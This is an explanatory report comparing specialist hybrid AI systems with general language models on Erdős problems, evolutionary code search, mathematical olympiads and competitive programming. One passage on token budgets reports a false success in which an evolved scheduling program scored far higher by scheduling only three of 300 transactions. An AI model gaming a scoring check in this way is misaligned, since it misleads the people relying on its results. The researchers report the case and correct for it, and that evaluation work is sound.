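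### AlphaProof Nexus with and without its extra parts

AlphaProof Nexus allows a more informative comparison, using a newer model on open research problems. Its most elaborate version solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, including two from 1970. The same version also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences. Gemini translated these conjectures into Lean, and the system first had to prove that each translated definition gave the right opening terms. The 44 include only conjectures that reviewers found to be correctly translated and previously unproven. The system also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

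Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran three simpler versions of the system on the nine Erdős problems. In these versions and the full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof in Lean and revises it using the error messages. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, Gemini adds notes with lessons for the next session.

| Version | AlphaProof fills gaps | Evolutionary search | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
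| Basic | No | No | 100, with one copy of the agent each |
| With AlphaProof | Yes | No | 100, with one copy each |
| With evolution | No | Yes | 10, with ten copies each |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 10, with ten copies each |

Evolutionary search needs to score unfinished proofs, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. The two versions with evolution therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to compare unfinished proofs and rank them by how promising they look. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, then uses a formula related to AlphaZero's search formula to choose which proofs to develop.

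The basic version solved all nine problems. The full version cost a half to a fifth as much on two hard ones, problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. Adding AlphaProof without evolution reduced the cost of two of the six problems for which the main comparison gives costs, and made little difference to the cost of the other four.

Problem 125 illustrates how a specialised prover can help. It concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and the second with only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. The system proved that they don't. In one run, AlphaProof proved all but one of the steps in Gemini's outline. Gemini split the remaining step into three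 smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved those as well.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than removing the extra parts. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic version with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof's tree search also solved none.

This is the strongest evidence that the model matters most, but Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems because the full version had already solved them. That selection favoured the full version, which makes the basic version's perfect score more impressive. But nobody knows how many of the 353 problems the basic version would have solved, or whether it would have solved some that the full version missed. The cost comparison is also rough, because costs vary widely from run to run and the versions with evolution made only ten attempts per problem.

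The developers chose the full version because, when they planned the work, simple loops did poorly on competition problems. They attribute the basic version's later success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. They think the full version's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

Evolutionary search might be more useful for the problems AlphaEvolve works on, where every valid candidate gets a score. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve as the evolutionary system and compared it with two much simpler methods:

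- **Independent sampling** asks the model for a program many times with the same prompt and keeps the best one.
- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of programs and shows the model a random selection of those that ran before it writes the next batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same brief prompts. The table shows five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The uncertainty inequality limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be.

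| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
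| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, its added complexity gave it no clear advantage at this budget.

The kissing number is the main exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. Evolution alone can't explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves its programs and did worst. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its users gave it more expert knowledge, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

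AlphaEvolve's budget for the kissing number is unknown, but the cost of a later run on a different task gives a sense of scale. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search with AlphaEvolve and Gemini 3.5 Flash that tested about 6,400 programs. At list prices, the model's input and output cost about $5,400, or 270 times the budget in the simple comparison.

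### How people formulate the problem

For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods had stopped at the same value, so Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem instead of changing the search. The new version was easier to optimise and allowed a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from AlphaEvolve's search, which had lowered the earlier record from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

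Advice in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total and suggests, among other things, putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result is consistent with AlphaEvolve's large improvement on Nikodym sets after a single hint.

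The way a problem is formulated and the advice a system is given can make a hybrid appear to have a better search or a better model than it does. A fair comparison has to give every system the same formulation and advice.

### How to count the budget

Results also depend on how many times researchers run a system. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Each system had 40 runs per task, and each run tried 200 programs. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres, the system EvoX ranked last when judged by a typical single run but first when judged by the best of 40. Published comparisons often use one to three runs, so the system that ranks first may not be the best.

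A large number of runs can also make up for a small model, at least on an easy enough problem. On the 26-circle packing problem, the expected best score from 40 runs of EvoX was 2.6360, about the same as the record ShinkaEvolve had set.

Even when two methods generate the same number of programs, an evolutionary system uses more tokens than independent sampling because it includes earlier programs in each prompt. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution, but only 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. With a million tokens, an evolutionary system that uses 23,000 per program would try about 43 programs, while independent sampling at 5,000 per program would try 200.

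When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28%. The team suggests that small edits to a good program keep improving it on this problem, while a fresh attempt is usually almost as good on the other problems.

These figures exclude some false successes. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions, and the evolutionary system scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling because its program scheduled only three of them. Once the team required complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

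The comparison probably understates what evolution can do with a larger budget, because the evolutionary systems were still finding better programs at the end, when independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which tests programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services, gives clearer evidence for evolution. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 programs per run, three versions of evolutionary search kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first attempts. But each method generated the same number of programs, so the evolutionary versions may have used more tokens.

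### When building on earlier attempts helps

A search is likely to be most useful when it gives the model information it couldn't have had at the start. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this in a preregistered study of 1,750 runs on nine tasks. In each run, a model revised an instruction or a short program after seeing some of its errors. Every revision started from the best candidate so far in one version of the test, and from the original in the other.

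One task was to sort customer messages into six queues. The original instruction didn't name the queues, and their names appeared only in the feedback on errors. A model that writes a new instruction from scratch each time can use only the names in its latest feedback, while one that revises its best instruction can keep the names it has already found.

With GPT-4.1 mini, building on the best candidate raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. Yang and Shi tried the larger GPT-4.1 on three tasks and found no clear gain over GPT-4.1 mini. Building on earlier attempts still added 38 points with the larger model.

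This is evidence that search matters more than model size, but the result depends partly on the choice of tasks. Most of them relied on rules that the researchers had deliberately withheld, and a stronger model has little advantage in guessing arbitrary names. In mathematics, by contrast, a stronger model may already have learned a useful theorem or be able to combine two familiar arguments.

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, let the model write its own test cases and run experiments on its current program between official tests. They compared this with an otherwise identical system that couldn't run experiments, and with OpenEvolve, a public imitation of AlphaEvolve. The two tasks were packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. With each of three small models, the version with experiments produced the best programs on average on both tasks. It also needed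 far fewer official tests to match the other systems' final results, at a similar cost.

But additional structure doesn't always help. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system in which a model had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The system produced a program that outperformed a standard tool at finding recurring patterns in DNA. To find out why, Smith ran a preregistered ablation comparing ten versions of the system with repeated sampling from the same model. Seven did no better than sampling, and the complete system did worse while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

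Smith concludes that the model drew on what it had learned in training, and that the search mainly selected its best outputs. That is a broad conclusion from one main task, but the result suggests that a scaffold imitating a scientist's working habits may contribute little unless it gives the model something new to work with.

### Tests that change only the model

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report one of the few large comparisons that kept the search fixed and changed only the model. They ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities and equations that fit a set of data. Each model had two runs per task and 300 attempts per run, for a total of 72,000 calls across all models.

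Models that did better without evolutionary search generally also did better with it, but the relationship was far from exact. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started with routes of about the same length through 60 cities, but Gemini kept finding shorter ones while Mistral produced many new routes that were no better. Across the tasks, the best predictor of success was how often a model made even a small improvement, while how much its suggestions differed from earlier ones had almost no predictive value.

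The team also replaced some of a good model's suggestions with those of a model that had similar initial ability but was worse at refining solutions. Results fell sharply on two of three tasks and less consistently on the third. The underlying model therefore mattered a lot, but its score on a single attempt only partly predicted how well it would work in a hybrid. The models in this study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old, and newer ones may differ less in this respect.

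Two smaller comparisons also found that the model affected the results:

- *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model for evolving a route-planning algorithm. With the same number of search steps, Gemini's algorithm was the best on three of four groups of problems. All three models' algorithms beat the original one.
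- *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with an expensive one. The cheap model could therefore still be the better buy, but on Nikodym sets it fell short.

The value of the search can also change with the model. Oved and colleagues repeated their token comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of their five tasks. Evolution beat independent sampling by an average of 30%, compared with about 2% on the same tasks with GPT-5 mini. On the data-transfer task, the advantage was almost nothing with GPT-5 mini but more than 50% with Gemini. So even a precise measurement of what evolution adds may apply only to the model tested.

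### Why the contributions are hard to separate

The results from AlphaProof Nexus may mean that a hybrid needs a language model above some minimum level of ability. Below that level, a simple loop might never assemble a proof, and above it, a better search would mostly save money. Such a threshold could also explain why FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, if small ones could already write the few lines of code it needed. But the evidence for a threshold comes mainly from nine problems that the researchers did not choose at random.

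A better test would pair each of several models with each of several search methods, using the same problems, prompts and spending limits throughout. This would be expensive at the scale where hybrids make discoveries. Testing five models with four search methods, with ten runs of each combination, would take 200 runs. At $5,400 per run, that is about $1.1 million for a single task.

Even that experiment would not fully settle whether hybrids are generalists, because a newer Gemini model could make AlphaProof Nexus stronger just because it had more training in mathematics. Researchers would also have to measure how much the same models improved at unrelated work.

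For now, the Nexus proofs are better evidence of progress in language models than a new packing record would be. The system no longer found the proofs when the researchers substituted smaller models. A packing record may result as much from a larger budget or a better formulation of the problem as from a better model, and GPT-5 mini could match one with enough runs.

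## Olympiad mathematics: a specialist milestone repeated by general models

Specialist systems came within a point of olympiad gold in 2024, and general models have attempted the same contest since. This makes the olympiad a rare chance to see whether general models reach a milestone after specialists do. If they usually follow soon after, forecasters can treat a specialist's success as an early warning of similar ability in general models.

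General models started well behind. By early summer 2025, the best public ones could solve two of the six problems on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format and similar difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributed this to reinforcement learning that had relied heavily on problems with short answers, while olympiad graders want a complete proof. Before the July contest, Epoch AI put the chance that any language model would solve three problems at 60%. It considered AlphaProof separately because that system could only do mathematics, and gave it a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result.

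### Gold in 2025

General models did much better than that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced in July 2025 that its language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session. Neither used tools or the internet, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Google DeepMind (2025) contrasted this with its result from the year before, when experts first had to translate the problems.

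TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI instead had three former medallists grade its proofs, and they agreed on every score. The organisers had invited OpenAI to a formal-language version of the contest, but the company declined because it was focusing on natural language.

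OpenAI and Google also described their preparation differently. OpenAI said it had not used a narrow, task-specific method, and credited advances in general reinforcement learning and in letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Google was more open about preparing its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, for the olympiad. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google said it trained Gemini with theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

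Hints and worked solutions don't make Gemini a specialist, any more than coaching makes a student one. But Gemini was also trained on theorem-proving data, and it is unclear, as with OpenAI's model, how much its other work improved.

Harmonic's Aristotle, a specialist in formal proof, solved the same five problems as the general models, with its proofs written in Lean.

The two laboratories that won gold medals at the 2025 olympiad used unreleased models, and the models available to the public that summer scored considerably lower. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, found that the public models it evaluated scored below 40% on the olympiad.

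### How hard the 2025 problems were

Two weeks after the announcements, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest could not show whether general models had caught up with AlphaProof. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the 2025 problems from 5 (easy by olympiad standards) to 50 (a problem he calls "brutal").

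| Problem | Subject | Rating | General models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40. No problem on the 2025 exam was rated between 25 and 50, so the general models had no opportunity to match that result. For the same reason, Harmonic could not show that its system had overtaken AlphaProof. This was bad luck, since the 2025 olympiad was one of only two since 2000 with five problems rated 25 or lower.

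Nor did the five solved problems reveal much that was new. In May 2025, Google had announced that Deep Think could solve a USAMO problem rated 30. Problem 3, the hardest that the models solved in July, gives way to fairly obvious steps. It concerns functions *f* from the positive whole numbers to themselves for which, for every *a* and *b*,

$$f(a)\ \text{divides}\ b^{a}-f(b)^{f(a)}$$

The task is to find the smallest *c* such that *f*(*n*) never exceeds *cn*. A natural first step is to set *a* and *b* equal to *n*, which shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*<sup>*n*</sup> − *f*(*n*)<sup>*f*(*n*)</sup>. Since *f*(*n*) also divides the second term, it must divide *n*<sup>*n*</sup>. Trying prime numbers next shows that, unless *f*(*n*) always equals *n*, every value of *f* is a power of 2. A few more steps give the answer, *c* = 4. OpenAI's and Google's models both used this approach.

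The models had more trouble with problem 1, which was the easiest for people. It involves covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that one line must run along a side, and that removing it leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. The models proved this with paragraphs of algebra, probably because they lack spatial intuition.

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No language model found the right number.

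Epoch AI credited the models with reliability. Each had a single submission per problem, and neither left a logical gap in its five proofs. No program can check with certainty a proof written in ordinary language, so the result was some evidence that language models can meet a demanding standard without a verifier.

The difficulty argument is convincing only about who could solve the hardest problem, and AlphaProof's lead there may not have meant much. Its proof of the 2024 problem repeatedly applied the given condition in a long analysis of cases, and resembled none of the seven solutions in the graders' guide. Epoch AI doubted that this approach would work for most interesting mathematics. The general models were already ahead in breadth in 2025, when one model handled geometry and the other subjects without hand translation. In 2024, covering the same subjects had taken two systems and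 a team of experts to translate the problems.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. It was the lightest of three models in its family. RedNote submitted the solutions to the organisers for grading. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to answer within a time limit. Huawei also announced full marks for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

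Other general models did equally well outside the official process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general model released that month, describes a test without tools or a scaffold. Claude wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one preselected solution per problem and gave each full marks. Claude's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so it could not have learned the solutions during training.

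Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems and reported 42 points for each. Three were general models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The fourth was Axiom Math's AxiomProver, a formal specialist that, unlike earlier ones, did not need experts to translate the problems for it. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and writes a proof, which a separate program checks.

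| Year | System | Type | Proofs | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialists | Formal | 28 | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with olympiad preparation | Ordinary language | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General, by OpenAI's account | Ordinary language | 35 | Three former medallists |
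| 2025 | Aristotle | Specialist | Lean | Five problems solved | Lean |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | General | Ordinary language | 42 | Olympiad organisers |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General | Ordinary language | 42 | Three models, then human experts |
| 2026 | Axiom Math's system | Specialist | Lean | 42 | Reported by Das |

Neither general models nor specialist systems clearly led in 2026. A general model had the best-documented perfect score, but a contest can't rank systems that all get full marks. Cost may now distinguish them better than scores. The software company Cline ran eight general models on the same problems, with two other models as graders, and put its main result in the title of its write-up, *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*.

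General models had very probably overtaken the AlphaProof of 2024 by July 2026, which mostly settles the question Epoch AI had left open. The gold threshold in 2026 was 29 points, the same as in 2024, which suggests that strong students found the two exams about equally hard. The specialists scored 28 in 2024, and several general models scored 42 in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because problems that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for machines. But it fits the experiment on Erdős problems, in which Gemini in a simple Lean loop did far better than AlphaProof's own tree search. It is still unknown whether general models had already overtaken the 2024 AlphaProof by July 2025.

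### The Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast

In early 2022, two well-known writers on AI risk gave probabilities that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. They were looking for a disagreement that would be settled soon. Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be fairly gradual, gave 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps were more likely, gave more than 16%.

The event happened in the last year that counted, so Yudkowsky did better, but this is only modest evidence for his side. Both had thought gold unlikely, though Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky's side by about two to one.

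It was less clear what kind of system should count. The two had borrowed their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and must answer in Lean, within the time students get. A system specialized in formal proofs could therefore have qualified. AlphaProof failed to meet the conditions in 2024 both because it scored one point too few and because it took days.

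After the 2025 results, a commenter on LessWrong objected that many forecasts had not distinguished between a system built on formal methods and a general language model. The commenter thought the two outcomes called for different updates, which seems right. A gold medal for a model that writes ordinary prose suggested that a more widely useful kind of system was improving quickly, while one for an improved AlphaProof would have shown that a known method could go a little further. Neither forecaster had given a separate probability for a general model winning gold, so we can't tell from their numbers which of them would have been more surprised.

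Whether formal systems counted did not affect the outcome, because general models reached gold within the time limit. It would have mattered a great deal if only Harmonic had succeeded.

### Whether a specialist's success devalues the test

Another LessWrong commenter was more sceptical. AlphaProof had already shown that a machine can solve olympiad problems without general intelligence, so a language model that solves them may have learned something equally narrow. Because proofs can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked, training might have given the model a kind of internal proof checker that is useless for other work.

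Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a laboratory's new methods improve a model at everything or mainly at mathematics, and gives each possibility 50%. If the model has an 80% chance of winning gold in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, a gold medal raises the probability of broad improvement only to 57%. Before AlphaProof, the forecaster might have thought gold nearly impossible without broad improvement, in which case the same medal would have been strong evidence for it.

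A forecaster can look at more than the olympiad medal. Claude Opus 5 is a commercial product that people use for programming and office work. Anthropic reports that it is substantially stronger than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, in all areas, with the largest gains in programming, computer use and long projects. Its olympiad result therefore came with progress in many other fields, which could not have been true of AlphaProof.

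But developers train models on many kinds of work at once, so skills can improve together without one helping another. If skills transfer, a model's work in contract law should improve whenever its mathematics does; otherwise, it will improve only when developers find a way to train for it.

Among the olympiad results, the sceptical argument is strongest for those from 2025, because the models were unreleased and outsiders could not test their other abilities. It is weaker for 2026, when anyone could give the same model both mathematical proofs and unrelated work, such as a lease to review.

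### The lag between specialists and general models

The usual way to state the lag is from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in July 2024 to the two general models in July 2025, which is 12 months. Other choices of milestone give other answers:

| Milestone | First specialist | First general model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 28 points | July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Gold | July 2025 | July 2025 | None |
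| A problem as hard as AlphaProof's hardest | July 2024 | Probably by July 2026 | Probably at most 24 months |
| Perfect score | July 2026 | July 2026 | None |

The 12-month lag is imprecise because the olympiad takes place only once a year. The specialists might have become able to score 28 points at any time between the 2023 and 2024 contests, and the general models at any time between the 2024 and 2025 contests. So the real lag could have been anything from almost nothing to almost two years.

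The two results weren't independent. Google DeepMind built both AlphaProof and Gemini, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Deep Think had trained partly on data from AlphaProof. If so, AlphaProof helped produce the general model's result, which might otherwise have come later. AlphaProof also relied on Gemini for its practice problems.

The olympiad is also an unusual case to generalise from, because it attracts attention partly for how quickly general models followed the specialists. In chess, a specialist beat the world champion in 1997, and no general language model matched it for more than two decades, mainly because nobody could yet build a capable one. The lag in mathematics was short partly because AlphaProof arrived when general models were already improving fast and companies were competing to train them on mathematics. A specialist that appears today might have general rivals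 within a year if its field has plenty of training data and clear standards, but it could stay ahead for much longer in a field that developers neglect.

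## Competitive programming from AlphaCode to general reasoning models

Programming contests track AI ability in finer detail than the mathematical olympiad, which takes place once a year and has no beginners. Codeforces, a website with hundreds of thousands of users, holds contests every week and rates everyone who enters, from novices to world champions. DeepMind rated a hybrid system on this scale in 2022, and OpenAI has since rated several general models on it.

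### Ratings and percentiles

In a typical contest, people have about three hours to write programs for five to ten problems. A server runs each program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Slow or incorrect submissions lower a contestant's score.

Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. If contestants A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the estimated probability that A finishes ahead of B is

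$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two people with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger person's chance to 91%, and a lead of 800 raises it to 99%.

Percentiles are harder to compare because they depend on who is in the group. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reports two very different percentiles for the same system. Over ten simulated contests, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of entrants, slightly below the middle. Yet its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of the people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This is probably because strong contestants enter more often, so they make up a larger share of any single contest than of everyone who competed in those six months. Neither group includes the many programmers who never enter contests.

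### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode was a hybrid with a lot of domain training. DeepMind first trained its language models on 715 gigabytes of public code, which taught them to write fluent programs but left them able to solve very few contest problems. The team then trained them further on past contest problems and people's solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode went through four steps:

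1. The model wrote a very large number of programs, up to a million.
2. AlphaCode ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed.
3. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved, so that it wouldn't waste submissions on near copies.
4. It submitted at most ten programs.

A problem called Backspace shows how the filter helps. The task is to decide whether someone typing a given string could produce a target string by pressing Backspace instead of some letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". A program that checks only whether the target's letters occur in the right order would wrongly accept "bb". The example tests include this case, so the filter would remove that program. AlphaCode's successful solution compares the two strings from the end. When the last letters differ, it drops two letters from the typed string,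 because pressing Backspace skips one letter and deletes the one before it.

Example tests are a much weaker verifier than Lean, since a wrong program can pass them. Li and colleagues found that even with the full sets of tests in earlier collections of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed were wrong. They cut this to 4% in their own collection by writing more tests. The best version of AlphaCode solved 34.2% of new problems from that collection with ten submissions per problem.

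AlphaCode 2 followed in 2023, with stronger models, more training on contests and a learned method for ranking candidates. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. It is unclear what rating that corresponds to. If the percentile is among all active users, the rating would be somewhat below 1673, which OpenAI places at the 89th percentile. If it is among entrants in particular contests, as in AlphaCode's first figure, the rating could be considerably higher.

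### Three OpenAI systems on Codeforces

El-Kishky and colleagues compared two ways to improve a general model at programming contests. One added a contest strategy designed by people, and the other continued the model's reinforcement learning and let it find its own methods.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a general model, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model could also run code while it worked. For the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad, OpenAI built a specialised version, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a selection strategy similar to AlphaCode's. OpenAI trained o1's general successor, o3, with much more reinforcement learning and gave it no hand-written strategy for programming.

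The team tested the systems on 12 Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an earlier version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
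| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. The extra training added 134 points, and the full strategy added the other 407. The simplest part of the strategy, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, contributed 285 of those 407 points, and the much more elaborate remainder contributed 122.

o3, the general successor, then gained another 510 points over the full o1-ioi system. Under the rating formula, it would finish ahead of that system about 95% of the time. El-Kishky and colleagues estimate that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants in the world. The best human contestants were still well ahead, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

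### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, spread over two days. Each problem consists of subtasks, usually with different limits on the input, so a slow but correct program can earn some of the points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under these rules. The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. To compare them, the model wrote other programs to generate random test inputs and check that they were valid. The scaffold grouped programs with identical outputs and ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests. It then submitted the most promising programs, starting with the hardest subtasks. People had tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

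El-Kishky and colleagues later ran o3 on the same six problems:

| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-written strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Longest computation, from 1,024 attempts | 50 | 396 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points. o1-ioi's score of 213 put it at the 49th percentile, close to where AlphaCode had ranked in ordinary Codeforces contests. The o1-ioi result with 10,000 submissions shows that the model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection strategy couldn't pick them out. The o3 run reached gold within the normal submission limit, with fewer attempts and a very simple rule for choosing among them.

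One reason may be that o3 tested its own work better. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. If the answers differed, it had found a mistake. In one example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, for which trying every possibility takes almost no time. OpenAI's engineers had not written this check into a scaffold, and El-Kishky and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning. The check did part of what o1-ioi's generated tests had done, a first sign that training can replace part of a search procedure.

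### The selection that remained around o3

The Codeforces rating still depended on a selection step outside o3's chain of reasoning. For each problem, o3 made 1,162 attempts, and a learned scoring function ranked them so that the team could submit the ten ranked highest. This mattered most on problems that o3 rarely solved. On one such problem, only nine of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten attempts chosen at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time, but the fourth attempt in the ranked list was correct.

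The paper's results for individual problems allow an estimate of the ranking's total effect. With ranking, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems. For 11 of those 73, ten random attempts would more likely than not have failed, and o3 would have solved only about two of the 11. Without ranking, o3 would therefore still have solved most of the problems, but its rating would have been lower because the problems it lost would mostly have been hard ones with high scores.

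### General models in the contests of 2025

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites a dozen of the world's best programmers to its finals each year. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving a program for an open-ended task. Such tasks resemble AlphaEvolve's, since a computer scores every answer and nobody knows the best possible one. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour final in 2025 but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the other division, in which contestants must find exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems. If heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) is right that the entry was specially adapted, the result is little evidence of what general models can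 do.

OpenAI's entry at that year's IOI is better evidence. The company used an ensemble of general reasoning models and, unlike in 2024, did not train a model specifically for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). Under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, the ensemble earned a gold-level score that only five of the 330 human contestants beat.

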